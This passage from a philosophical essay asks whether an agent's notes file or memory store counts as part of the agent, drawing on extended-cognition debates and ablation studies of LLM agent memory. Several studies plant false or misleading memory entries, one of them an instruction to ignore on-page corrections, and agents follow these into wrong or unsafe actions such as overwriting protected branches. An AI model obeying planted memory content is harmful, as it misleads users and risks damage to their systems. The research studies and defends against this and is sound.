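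The philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman objected that talk of a process being "inside" a thing is only a metaphor, with no translation into physical theory. Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, answers that when the metal strip in a thermostat warms, the strip expands and the room does not. That is true, but the example works because everyone agrees where expansion happens. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is a different process, and both the strip and the air conditioner are parts of it. Compiling a table of bridges with a notes file could be like the strip's expansion or like the control of the room's temperature. The thermostat example therefore shows that connection doesn't establish parthood, but not that the notes file lies outside the agent's remembering.

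Some philosophers argue first that a person and a tool form a cognitive system, and then that cognition happens throughout it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, reply that a part of a system need not do what the system does. The thermostat in an air-conditioning system opens and closes a circuit but doesn't condition the air. Mainen regards a language model with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system, rather than a model with a tool, provided the model really consults the store. Adams and Aizawa could accept that and still deny that any thinking happens in the store.

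This reply may be compatible with a notes file being part of an agent. A person's kidneys are part of the person although they don't think. If a notebook can likewise belong to a cognitive system without thinking, a notes file might be part of an agent in the same sense. The objection is strongest against the claim that the agent's remembering takes place partly in the file.

### Non-derived content

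If connection isn't enough, something else has to distinguish thinking from other processes. Adams and Aizawa propose two necessary conditions, the first of which is that thinking must involve representations with non-derived content. A representation's content is what it is about. The numeral 1931 on a page stands for a number because people have agreed to use numerals that way, so its content is derived. A state of Inga's brain can be a memory that the museum is on 53rd Street without anyone agreeing on what it means, so its content is non-derived. Otto's notes have only derived content, so on this view they are not beliefs.

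The second condition is that the causal process must be of the right kind. A program could in principle hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list, but that would not be thinking. Human memory also follows regularities that notepads and hard disks do not, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any science will find laws that cover brains, address books and strings tied around fingers all at once.

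In their view, a machine that ran the same program as a human mind would not be thinking unless its states had non-derived content. But they accept that thinking could have turned out to happen partly outside the head, just as some spiders digest prey outside their own bodies by injecting enzymes into it. They also imagine synthetic cells that replace the light-sensitive cells of the eye and work just as the natural ones do. If perception is cognitive and starts at the retina, those cells would be part of a cognitive process. Evidence can therefore help settle where thinking takes place, but it has to concern how a component works and what gives its states meaning, and removing the component doesn't provide that evidence.

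### Cognition embedded in its surroundings

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on non-derived content. On the hypothesis of embedded cognition, thinking depends heavily on objects outside the body, often in surprising ways, but doesn't include them. On the hypothesis of extended cognition, thinking includes some of them. Both predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook, so an ablation can't decide between them. Rupert instead appeals to conservatism, the principle that when two theories explain the same results, we should prefer the one that requires fewer changes to what we already accept.

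He thinks the extended view requires large changes. Anyone who can telephone directory enquiries, and trusts the answers, has constant and easy access to every listed number. By the first three of Clark and Chalmers' conditions, such a person already has a belief about each of those numbers. The condition of past endorsement would exclude these beliefs, but endorsement is a conscious act that takes place in the head. Relying on that condition gives the head the special status that the extended view was supposed to deny it.

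Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, defends extended cognition but agrees that the embedded view is the default. He discusses an experiment by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues in which children memorised a list, solved mathematical problems and then recalled the list. Children who could gesture during the problems recalled more than children who had to keep their hands still. Goldin-Meadow explains this by proposing that gesturing took over some of the work and left more of the brain free for the list. Wheeler accepts that this may be right, but points out that storing telephone numbers in a smartphone also frees up memory, which alone doesn't make the phone part of anyone's thinking. The effect of removal therefore fits both the embedded and extended views even for gesture, which Krickel thought the most promising case.

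Rupert also argues that internal and external memory behave too differently to count as one kind of thing. In one type of experiment, people learn which men are married to which women. The experimenter then announces that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and people learn the new pairs more slowly because the old ones interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook should have no such trouble. In a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people who made up their own sentence to link two words, such as "cow" and "ball", remembered the pair better than people who read a ready-made sentence. Both sentences would be equally easy to look up in a notebook.

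Rupert didn't test the notebooks, but his predictions about them are hard to doubt. The comparison is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because its own memory need not resemble a person's. A researcher could put two conflicting lists either directly in the agent's context window or in its notes file, and compare the errors. But the agent reads the notes file into the same context window, so the two conditions might produce the same errors.

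Rupert also argued that researchers in artificial intelligence want self-contained systems that work in many environments, and would gain nothing from treating the environment as part of the system. This argument is weaker now that engineers routinely supply a base model with a harness and a memory store that go with it from job to job.

### The part's role in the whole

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, thinks the two sides are partly talking past each other. In a passage that the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) reproduces, he finds it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a part is cognitive by itself. In his view, a neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and what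 matters is the role the part plays in the whole system.

This answers the joke but not the thermostat example. A sceptic can agree that no single part has to think and still ask which roles make something part of thinking and which merely support it. Wilson and Clark, in *How to Situate Cognition*, use an example from biology. The mole cricket digs a burrow that amplifies its song, and the physiologist J. Scott Turner argues that such structures are part of the animal's physiology. But someone who isn't already persuaded that a notebook can be part of thinking can say that the cricket sings and the burrow only makes the song louder.

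Other defenders answer Rupert by giving up the idea that outer parts must resemble inner ones. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, the philosopher John Sutton writes that external processes "need not mimic or replicate" internal ones. A notebook is useful partly because old entries don't interfere with new ones, so on this view the differences that Rupert describes are a reason to combine a notebook with biological memory. This reply removes one argument against extension, but it doesn't give a reason to count the notebook as part of the agent, since tools also differ usefully from their users.

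Khan and Lipizzi claim only that a store the agent reads and writes within a step of reasoning has the same functional role as the context window, which researchers already call an agent's working memory. This claim applies at a level of description where the smallest unit is one step of reasoning. They accept that the answer then depends on the agent's pace, so a store with a 110-millisecond delay could be working memory for a slow enough agent. But the boundary now also depends on the chosen level of description. If we describe the base model's computation separately from the lookup, the store is outside the boundary again.

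### Degrees of integration and extracted skills

Another response is to drop the yes-or-no question. Wilson and Clark classify extensions by the kind of resource and by how durable and reliable the connection is. In 2015 the philosopher Richard Heersmink proposed eight dimensions of integration between an agent and a resource, each a matter of degree. The table applies these dimensions to the bridge agent.

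| Dimension | Question about the notes file |
|---|---|
| Information flow | Does the agent only read the file, or also write to it? |
| Reliability | Can the agent get at the file whenever it needs to? |
| Durability | How long does the agent go on using the same file? |
| Trust | Does the agent act on entries without checking them? |
| Procedural transparency | How little effort does it take to use the file? |
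| Informational transparency | How easily can the agent interpret an entry? |
| Individualization | Would another agent's file serve just as well? |
| Transformation | Has using the file changed the agent's own abilities? |

Perturbations can measure several of these. Corrupting an entry tests trust, for instance, and swapping in another agent's notes tests individualization. A component can score high on one dimension and low on another. The bridge agent may trust its file completely even though using it hasn't changed the base model's weights. Sceptics can accept the whole profile, because every row describes a relation between the agent and the file. That may be all that matters to an engineer, but the profile replaces the question of whether the file is part of the agent without answering it.

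Loock (2024), in *The Extracted Mind*, adds a third possibility to embedded and extended cognition. Loock argues that thinking is usually bounded, but some states, processes and skills can move out of it into advanced tools. A skill that has moved no longer belongs to the person, or to the person and tool together. An example might be the skill of finding the way, for a driver who lost it after relying on satellite navigation for years.

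Ablation alone can't distinguish an extracted skill from an extended one, because the driver gets lost without the device in both cases. A researcher would also have to test whether the device can plan the route without the driver. The bridge agent's subagent can probably summarise an engineering report for anyone who asks, which fits extraction better than extension. But delegating during a task doesn't make the base model worse at summarising, so a researcher would have to compare the base model before and after training with the subagent to find out whether the skill had moved.

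### Claims that don't depend on constitution

Even if Adams, Aizawa and Rupert are right, perturbation tests can support many claims about an agent. If changing a date in the file changes the same date in the table, and a sham control such as saving the file again unaltered does not, the agent used the file's contents. If the file and a web page conflict, the test shows which one the agent follows. These claims hold for a particular agent, task and set of alternatives, and are enough to decide what to back up or protect from tampering.

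Negative results can be evidence about whether a component is part of the agent, because even defenders of extended cognition require a component to contribute something. If no change to the file ever affected the agent, even after the researcher had removed every substitute, neither they nor their critics would have a reason to call the file part of the agent's remembering.

### Non-derived content in AI systems

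A sceptic who wants to draw the boundary needs a positive criterion, and non-derived content is hard to apply to language-model agents. The numeral 1931 in the notes file has derived content, but so does the same numeral in the context window after the agent reads the file, and so do the ordinary words in which the agent writes its reasoning. If derived content puts the file outside the agent's thinking, it also puts the context window and the written reasoning outside, leaving only the base model's weights and internal activity.

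Whether a model's internal states have non-derived content depends on which theory of content is correct. Adams and Aizawa mention several theories without choosing between them. On Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents something if its function within the system is to indicate that thing. Training adjusts the model's weights according to how well it performs, which arguably gives its internal states such functions. John Searle holds that content is a causal property of things like brains, which would probably exclude present computers. A critic might add that the model's content depends on ours because it learned from human writing. But children also learn most of what they know about bridges from other people, and the critic would have to explain why their thoughts aren't derived too.

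If nothing in the base model has non-derived content, the criterion excludes both the base model and the notes file, so it can't distinguish them. If something in the base model does have such content, the file should be examined for it too. Rupert, although he rejects extended cognition, warns that calling external representations derived seems to beg the question unless someone has first tried to apply the theories of content to them. A fair procedure would therefore be to choose a theory first and apply it to both the base model and the file. On Dretske's theory, an entry in the file might qualify if training had given the agent's notes the function of recording what the agent found. A sceptic could object that the entry has this function only because the base model reads it, but this objection would also exclude states inside the base model, which have their functions only because later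 stages of the computation use them.

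## Does a fall in performance show integration?

Engineers often judge how much an agent's memory matters by removing it. Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports that completion on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that span several sessions, fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent when a plain long context window replaced an agent's active memory. Du also discusses Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores working programs in a skill library. Du attributes a 15.3-fold difference in speed to the library and concludes that "the skill library was the performance". But a table in the same survey gives 15.3 as Voyager's lead over earlier Minecraft agents, not over Voyager without its library.

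On the dependence view, a fall in performance after an ablation measures how far the memory is part of the agent. On the other views, it is evidence only that the agent needs something the memory supplies. A driver who can't find a village without a map needs the map, even if they read it badly. To distinguish need from integration, researchers have to change the memory's contents while leaving the memory in place.

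### Content and presence

Deleting the bridge agent's notes file removes the dates in it. It also shortens the prompt and removes the heading that introduces the notes, and either change could affect the base model. A third condition separates these effects. The file stays, with the same heading and length, but its text is useless. If S is the success rate, then

S(intact) − S(removed) = [S(intact) − S(useless)] + [S(useless) − S(removed)]

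The first bracket is the content effect and the second is the presence effect. In the earlier example, removing the notes lowered the share of correct entries from 90 to 50 percent. If the agent gets 85 percent right when meaningless text of the same length replaces the notes, only 5 of those 40 points come from the notes' content. The other 35 come from the presence of text, perhaps because the heading prompted the model to check its work.

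*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses similar differences to choose which memories to show an agent. A memory's "utility" is the score with it minus the score without it, and its "stability" is the score with it minus the score with an altered version. Despite the name, a high stability value means that altering the memory removed its benefit, so stability is closer to a measure of the content effect.

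An irrelevant memory can serve as a placebo. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them fixed search results. A memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory about houseplants had no detectable effect overall, although some individual models responded to it. Most of the shift therefore came from the memory's content.

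### Records and summaries

Agents that learn from experience without retraining can keep raw experience, which is a step-by-step record of an earlier success, or condensed experience, which is a short summary of lessons from successes and failures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use what these memories say. They define experience faithfulness as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on the experience it receives. Their tests covered four memory systems, 13 models and nine environments, including question answering, mathematics, simulated household tasks and websites. Besides removing each kind of experience entirely, they altered it in five ways:

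| Intervention | Used on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | Deletes the content but keeps the line that introduces it |
| Shuffle | Raw records | Puts the steps in random order |
| Irrelevant | Both | Substitutes records of unrelated tasks, or generic remarks on subjects such as art |
| Corrupt | Summaries | Replaces some of the words with error markers |
| Filler | Summaries | Replaces all the text with symbols |

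Altering the raw records usually lowered performance much more than altering the summaries did. The table gives some results from G-Memory, a memory system for teams of agents, on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

| Model | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Irrelevant records in place of a curated set | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own past records emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
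| Qwen3-235B | Summaries replaced with filler | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agents' own past records shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |

Some of these falls may overstate how much the original records had helped. In one of the researchers' examples, the shuffled record begins with the verdict that the answer is correct and the action that submits it, before any search. An agent that imitates this record may submit its answer too early. The resulting fall would still be a content effect, but it would combine the loss of a good example with the harm done by a bad one. Emptying the records can't mislead an agent in this way, and it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by only 6.8 points.

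ReasoningBank is a memory system that stores only summaries. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the summaries lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. Altering the summaries also caused no consistent fall in success with three other models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the summaries help because of superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

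By a simple ablation test, these summaries would therefore count as part of the agent. Someone who holds the dependence view but counts only dependence on content would exclude them. The summaries also seem to fail Clark and Chalmers' condition of automatic endorsement, since an agent that does equally well with rows of symbols is probably not relying on the content of the entries. On Craver's account, the agent influences the summaries by writing them, but whether they influence the agent depends on whether the experimenter deletes or garbles them.

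### What an unchanged success rate can hide

These conclusions rely on success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent's behaviour changes. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, address this problem in a study of robot memory. They run the same n tasks with the original and the altered memory. If b tasks go from success to failure and c go from failure to success, then

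net benefit = (b − c)/n

outcome sensitivity = (b + c)/n

If the change makes 15 of 100 tasks fail and another 15 succeed, the net benefit is zero but the sensitivity is 30 percent.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar with the summaries when they examined web tasks that agents completed without them but failed with them. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent recalled advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and gave the wrong amount. Without the summaries, it opened the order and answered correctly. So the agent followed a summary's advice in this run, and other such cases may not show up in the average success rate.

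Outcomes can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of a memory. When Luo, Xie and colleagues repeated a robot's colour-memory task exactly, none of the 388 outcomes changed. But a sham control, which altered the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer could represent, changed 11.9 percent of them. Swapping in a record with a different key fact had no clear additional effect compared with swapping in one with the same fact. The robot was therefore sensitive to disturbances of its memory, but there was no good evidence that it used the fact.

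In another of their tests, a robot saw which drawer held an object and later had to choose that drawer when all were closed. Memory raised its success rate from 39.1 to 74.3 percent, the same as when the researchers supplied the right choice. In a separate test, the program that read the records changed its decisions only when the researchers changed the key fact.

### Why agents might ignore summaries

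Zhao and colleagues propose three causes, which have different implications for integration. One is that many summaries are vague or don't fit the task. Among the failures that appeared only with summaries, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 61 to 87 percent with two Qwen3 models and 19 to 45 percent with Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the rest, the agent relied on outdated assumptions about a page or drew a conclusion too early. A person should also ignore a useless note in their own notebook, so ignoring poor advice is not evidence that the notebook is badly integrated.

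The researchers also think models give summaries too little weight. They estimated the influence of each part of the prompt using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the model's representation of that part changed slightly. Summaries had little influence, raw records had more, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers of the network. This explanation does count against integration. But they measured influence just before the agent's last action, so they could have missed a summary that shaped the plan at the start.

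Their remaining explanation is that models already know enough to do some tasks. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62 percent with its memories intact and 63 to 65 percent with any of seven alterations to its records or summaries. On MuSiQue, a similar test, the alterations lowered its score from 48 percent to between 43 and 47 percent, but most of them raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-14B. With only 100 questions per test, differences this small could be due to chance. If an agent can answer without its memory, its accuracy is little evidence of how it would treat a memory that contradicted what it already knew.

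### Forked runs with blank and swapped notes

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the agents write their own notes in ordinary files, much as the bridge agent does. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on four kinds of long task: a series of related purchases (Shop), software repair (Coding), research in a fixed collection of documents (DeepResearch) and building machine-learning models (AutoResearch). During a long task the harness replaces the context window, and the agent loses whatever it hasn't saved.

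Immediately after the first replacement, the researchers split each eligible run into three copies. The first kept its notes. In the second, the notes files kept their names but were emptied. The third received notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. All three copies had the same tools, other files, remaining budget and random sampling state. The harness also reread one notes file, as required, without showing the agent the result, so the notes could affect the agent only if it opened them later.

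| Change in success, compared with intact notes | Blank notes | Another task's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four environments | −14.1 points | −11.5 points |
| Environment with the largest fall | Shop, −29.4 | DeepResearch, −16.7 |
| Average of the other three | −9.0 | −9.8 |

Blanking the notes and swapping them for another task's notes each lowered success in every environment. Because the files remained in place, these falls are evidence that their content affected performance. The falls also fit Clark and Chalmers' condition of constant use, since the agent had to open the files itself. The agent writes the notes and the notes change its later work, so the notes pass both of Craver's experiments. The swap is a better bottom-up experiment than blanking because another task's notes are the kind of content the agent normally produces, as the revised account's matching condition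 requires.

In Shop, blank files lowered performance by 29.4 points and another task's notes lowered it by at most 16.7, so those notes were at least 12.7 points better than blank files. They may have contained general advice that was useful for any purchase, or the blank files may have confused the agent. Either way, the loss of one customer's particular requirements can't explain the whole 29.4-point drop.

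In a further experiment, the trained agent could use only one notes file. Its success in Shop fell from 97.1 percent to zero, and it kept trying to write to other files. An agent trained under this limit learned to put everything in the one file and averaged 41.8 percent over the four environments, compared with 54.4 percent for the agent with all its files. The fall to zero therefore came largely from the first agent's habits rather than a need for several files. On the dependence view, the extra files are a large part of that agent, even though another agent of the same size can learn to manage without them. A view that emphasises smooth use could support the same conclusion, because an agent can become so accustomed to a tool that it works badly without it. The result is weak evidence on the self-maintenance view, since the agent was in the middle of a task.

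### A single wrong record

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, tested how much depends on one record in a coding agent's memory. A record might state whether a branch of a code repository is protected, which determines whether the agent may overwrite the branch's history. In 125 of the main experiment's 150 cases, the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 the right response was to stop.

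| Outcome | Correct record | Wrong record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe, all cases | 80.7% | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| Completed correctly, cases that required an operation | 76.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Unsafe action, all cases | 0% | 42.7% | 9.3% |

The percentages imply that the agent stopped correctly in at least 24 of the 25 stop cases in every condition, so nearly all the failures were in cases that required an operation. Removing the record lowered overall correctness by 35.4 points, and falsifying it lowered correctness by 42.0. That difference is fairly small, but the number of unsafe actions differed much more. The agent usually failed without doing harm when it had no record, but often did what the record implied when the record was false.

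An agent's actions can thus reveal a content effect that its success rate partly conceals. Peng and colleagues build this into their definition of a decision-critical record. If P is the action the agent proposes for task T with retrieved records S, and S′ is the same set with record r changed or removed, then r is decision-critical when

P(T, S′) ≠ P(T, S)

The definition doesn't require the new action to be worse. A proponent of the dependence view could adopt this definition as a better measure than success. For the view based on access and trust, the definition doesn't settle whether the agent would have questioned a less plausible record. It also covers only the bottom-up half of Craver's test, leaving out whether the agent's work changes the record.

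The researchers also ran sequences of four tasks in which only the stored memory carried over. Agents with a wrong record completed none of the first tasks and 1.0 percent of the later ones, so they showed no sign of repairing it. When the StateWise software checked and corrected records before the agent acted, agents completed 92.7 percent of the later tasks. On the self-maintenance view, this upkeep supports counting the record as part of the agent only if the software is also part of the agent.

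### Correct facts that agents don't use

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, studied tasks that required memory. For example, a user might agree on a refund in one session, and the agent would have to pay it in a later one. An automatic check made sure that the amount appeared nowhere else the agent could look. Without memory, agents completed none of these tasks.

In the hardest version, the user had revised the fact and the agent needed the latest value. With a store that retrieved entries by similarity of meaning, GPT-4.1-mini completed an average of 50 percent of these tasks across three domains, and ablating the store lowered that rate by 50 points. But the agent ignored the correct value in 25 of the 55 tasks (45 percent) in which the store returned it. The store scores high on the dependence view because the agent completes none of these tasks without it, but by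 Clark and Chalmers' standards the agent uses it poorly.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 45 percent, because the program that traced each value could miss values the agent had reformatted. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, all for this reason. The store also returned old values alongside new ones without marking which were newer, so an agent that picked the old refund had trusted its memory but chosen the wrong entry. With summaries that the system rewrote after each session, the same model completed an average of 80 to 100 percent of the hardest tasks, depending on the domain, so much of the problem was how the store presented its facts.

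Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. Even with full transcripts of earlier sessions, it completed only 75 percent of the revised-refund tasks. It quoted the remembered amounts but requested a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. It seems to have treated the memory as a record of the conversation but not as proof that anyone had authorised the refund, so this should not be scored as a failure to use memory.

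Other work has found a similar gap between remembering and acting, which *MemArbiter* (2026) calls the "Memory-Action Gap". In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the user preferences they remembered. Retrieval can still be the larger problem. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found that most failures on a test of questions about long conversations arose in retrieval. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent depending on the retrieval method. These results may differ partly because of the tasks, since repeating a fact in an answer is often easier than choosing the right action from it.

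### Need and uptake

A simple formula shows why the size of a fall is a poor guide to integration. Let u be an agent's uptake, the share of runs in which it acts on what a component says. Let s₁ be its success rate in those runs and s₀ its success rate otherwise. If the component has no presence effect, so that ignoring it is as good as not having it, then removing it lowers success by

u × (s₁ − s₀)

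The difference s₁ − s₀ measures how much the task depends on the information. The table shows the formula applied to two entries in the bridge agent's notes, using invented figures.

| Entry | Uptake u | s₁ | s₀ | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an obscure footbridge, which the agent often overlooks | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50 points |
| Date of the Golden Gate Bridge, which the agent always copies | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 4 points |

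Removing the footbridge entry causes the larger fall in performance, although the agent uses that entry only half the time. Removing the Golden Gate entry causes a small fall because the base model can usually give the date without it. A second copy of the notes would make the fall even smaller, because a backup can mask the effect of any single ablation.

If the dependence view measures dependence by success, it ranks the entries by the whole product, which puts the footbridge first. The view based on access and trust gives more weight to u, which puts the Golden Gate Bridge first. Both entries make a difference by the standard of Craver's bottom-up experiment, though a researcher would need many runs to detect the 4-point fall. Neither number is evidence about whether the agent would repair the entry, and a sceptic about extended cognition can accept both numbers without agreeing that the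 notes are part of the agent's thinking.

A researcher can estimate uptake for the footbridge from how often the agent gives the recorded date, since the agent has no other source for it. To measure uptake for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher has to put a false date in the notes, as in the test of whether the file is authoritative.

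## Does accepting false memories show integration?

Suppose the researcher puts a false date for the Golden Gate Bridge in the notes, and the agent copies it into the table. On Clark and Chalmers' conditions, this counts in favour of the file being part of the agent, since Otto also acts on a notebook entry as soon as he reads it. But it also looks like carelessness, because the base model has learned the right date, so the agent could have flagged the error. Which reading is better depends partly on how people treat their own memories. If people with healthy memories do some checking, an agent that never checks its notes doesn't treat them the way people treat their memories.

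### A word added to a saved list

Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, tested a very similar case with students and a computer file. Each student listened to a list of about twenty unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into the file. The researcher then switched off the screen for 30 seconds while the student counted backwards in sevens. When the screen came back on, the student used the file to write the words on paper, and rated from 0 to 100 percent how confident they were that each word had been on the list.

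Three lists went normally, which gave the students reason to trust the file. While they counted after the fourth, the researcher added an unrelated word, at the start of the file for 36 students and in the middle for another 36. All 72 students wrote the added word down. Other measures suggest that many of them had doubts:

| Measure | Word at the start | Word in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence that it had been on the list | 46% | 79% |
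| Students who wrote it down with 0% confidence | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Clearly described the addition when asked about the final list | 36% | 8% |
| Picked it out when told that a word might have been added | 53% | 28% |

Average confidence in the genuine words on that list was 89 percent, and a student guessing which word had been added would have been right about 5 percent of the time. The 19 students with no confidence in the added word wrote it down anyway. They may have relied on the file for what to write and on their own memory for how sure to be, or they may have thought their job was to copy the file. Either way, copying an entry is weak evidence of believing it, and the same is true of an agent that copies a false date into a table.

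In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) told 160 online participants to type only the words they thought had been on the list, which made copying less likely. Before any warning, 65 percent of one group and 78 percent of the other still typed the added word. About 93 percent typed the genuine word just before it.

Risko and colleagues also gave 40 students a surprise test without the file. In 60 percent of cases, the students said the added word had been on the final list. They said the same of 66 percent of the words that had been on it, 40 percent of words from the previous list and 2.5 percent of new words. The researchers conclude that the added word had entered the students' own memories. That is probably right, but the students had copied the word onto paper a minute or so earlier, so they may have remembered writing it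 and forgotten where it came from. None of these experiments compared the file with a list typed by someone else, so we can't tell whether people trust their own files more than any other plausible list.

### How people check their own memories

People do check what they remember, though mostly without trying. Pereira and colleagues draw on a model by the psychologists Goldsmith and Koriat, in which one process estimates how likely a remembered answer is to be right, and another determines whether that likelihood is high enough to report the answer. For example, someone might offer a doubtful answer in a pub quiz but not in court.

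This checking misses many false memories. In a 1995 experiment by Roediger and McDermott, people studied lists of related words and later claimed to have seen a related word that wasn't on the list about as often as they recognized words that were. *Can an LLM dream?* gave a similar test to its agent, which never made this mistake. The study's explanation is that the agent can't read back a word that nobody wrote to its memory. Accepting a false memory is quite normal for human memory, so it doesn't count against the notes file being part of the agent. A complete lack of checking would count against it, if Goldsmith and Koriat are right about how people check their memories.

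To check a file, people need some memory of what they put in it, and relying on the file weakens that memory. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) found that people who had relied on saved lists recalled far fewer words unaided than people who had not. They also produced an average of 1.35 words that had not been on the list, compared with 0.2 in the other group. In their last experiment, Pereira and colleagues warned some participants that they would not have the file at the test. These participants were less likely to accept an added word, perhaps because they had learned the real ones better.

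A warning about tampering also reduced acceptance of added words. After the fourth list, Pereira and colleagues told 32 students that a researcher had added a word. They then added another to the fifth list, and acceptance fell from 94 to 72 percent, although the students still accepted all the genuine words used for comparison. Two-thirds suspected an addition to the fifth list, but only a third could identify the word. Many were willing to check the file but seem to have had too little to check it against.

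### When the second record disappears

Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit in agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agents save plans and verified facts in a memory store. They can clear their own conversation history, leaving only the standing instructions, the user's question and the contents of the store in the context window. The researchers altered entries at different points in runs that had otherwise gone well. As described earlier, an agent accepted a false plan before it had gathered any evidence. When the researchers altered a fact several steps after the agent had saved it, the agent often noticed. When they altered a fact that the agent had saved before clearing its history, the agent never recovered. They don't report how often each outcome occurred.

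The history matters because it is a second record of the same facts. Suppose the bridge agent reads on a web page that an obscure footbridge opened in 1931, and the researcher changes the agent's note to 1934. The page is still in the context window and contradicts the note. The base model processes the whole window at every step, so it can detect the conflict without deliberately checking the note. Once the agent clears its history, only the false date remains. Zhu and colleagues call such an error undetectable in principle. That is too strong for facts on the web, because the agent could still have used its search tool to look them up again. But it had no reason to, since nothing in its context contradicted the note.

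A short calculation shows how much this affects what we can infer. Compare an agent that trusts its store and accepts every entry with an agent that checks entries when it can. Let d be the probability that the checking agent catches a particular false entry. Then

P(accepts | trusts) / P(accepts | checks) = 1/(1 − d)

After the history is gone, d is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1. Both agents would accept the entry, so acceptance is no evidence of trust. If d were 0.75 in the middle of a run, the trusting agent would be four times as likely as the other to accept the entry. Acceptance is therefore informative only when the agent could have checked the entry. Even then, the researcher needs to test whether the agent also accepts a false date on a web page, to rule out an agent that believes everything it reads.

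Agents can also fail to check content that never left the context window. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an agent without a memory store was solving a puzzle about a company, a city and two bands, and on its fifth turn it wrongly identified the company as Coca-Cola. It then spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that doesn't exist before giving up. An agent with memory tools saved each fact as it confirmed it and solved the puzzle. If the context window is part of the agent, then uncritical acceptance also happens inside the agent.

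### Wrong advice from memory

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied what happens after an agent accepts a wrong memory. They gave web-browsing agents short passages of advice that were plausible but wrong for the task, and divided the effect into entry, propagation and recovery. Entry is a change in the first action the memory could affect, propagation is the spread of that change to later actions, and recovery is a return to a correct path after leaving it.

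They measured entry by asking a language model to judge whether an agent's first action followed the advice. The table gives results for 77 tasks on simulated websites, where the agent could see the advice at every step. The success rates cover only the tasks where the agent followed the advice.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
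| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

All five models followed the advice at similar rates, but the stronger models' success fell further because they started with higher success rates. Only the falls for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B are large enough to rule out chance. The researchers had also picked tasks whose outcomes were sensitive to memory, which probably exaggerates the effect. They therefore built a second set of 231 tasks without selecting on outcomes, where wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points in the four models reported. These results show that uptake differs from need, since a researcher who judged integration by the fall in success would rank the models very differently from one who judged it by how often they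 followed the memory.

With Qwen3.5-27B, wrong advice did significantly more harm when it stayed visible throughout than when it appeared only at the first step. With the two Qwen models, agents that had left their usual course because of wrong advice returned to it in only 7 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 27 to 42 percent after helpful advice.

In one group of tasks, these agents could have checked the memory because the web page displayed an explicit correction, but the memory included an instruction to ignore it. Success fell from 25.0 percent to zero with Qwen3.5-27B and from 23.2 percent to zero with Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers had written that instruction, and the agents may have obeyed it as they would obey a user, without treating it as something they remembered. The same result with an ordinary record would be strong evidence that the agents trusted their memory.

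Chen and colleagues also moved the advice from the standing instructions to the bottom of each web page. This changed the harm by no more than half a point for any of the three models tested. The agents followed the same words about equally well in either place, which is a reason to doubt that compliance reflects a special relation to a memory store.

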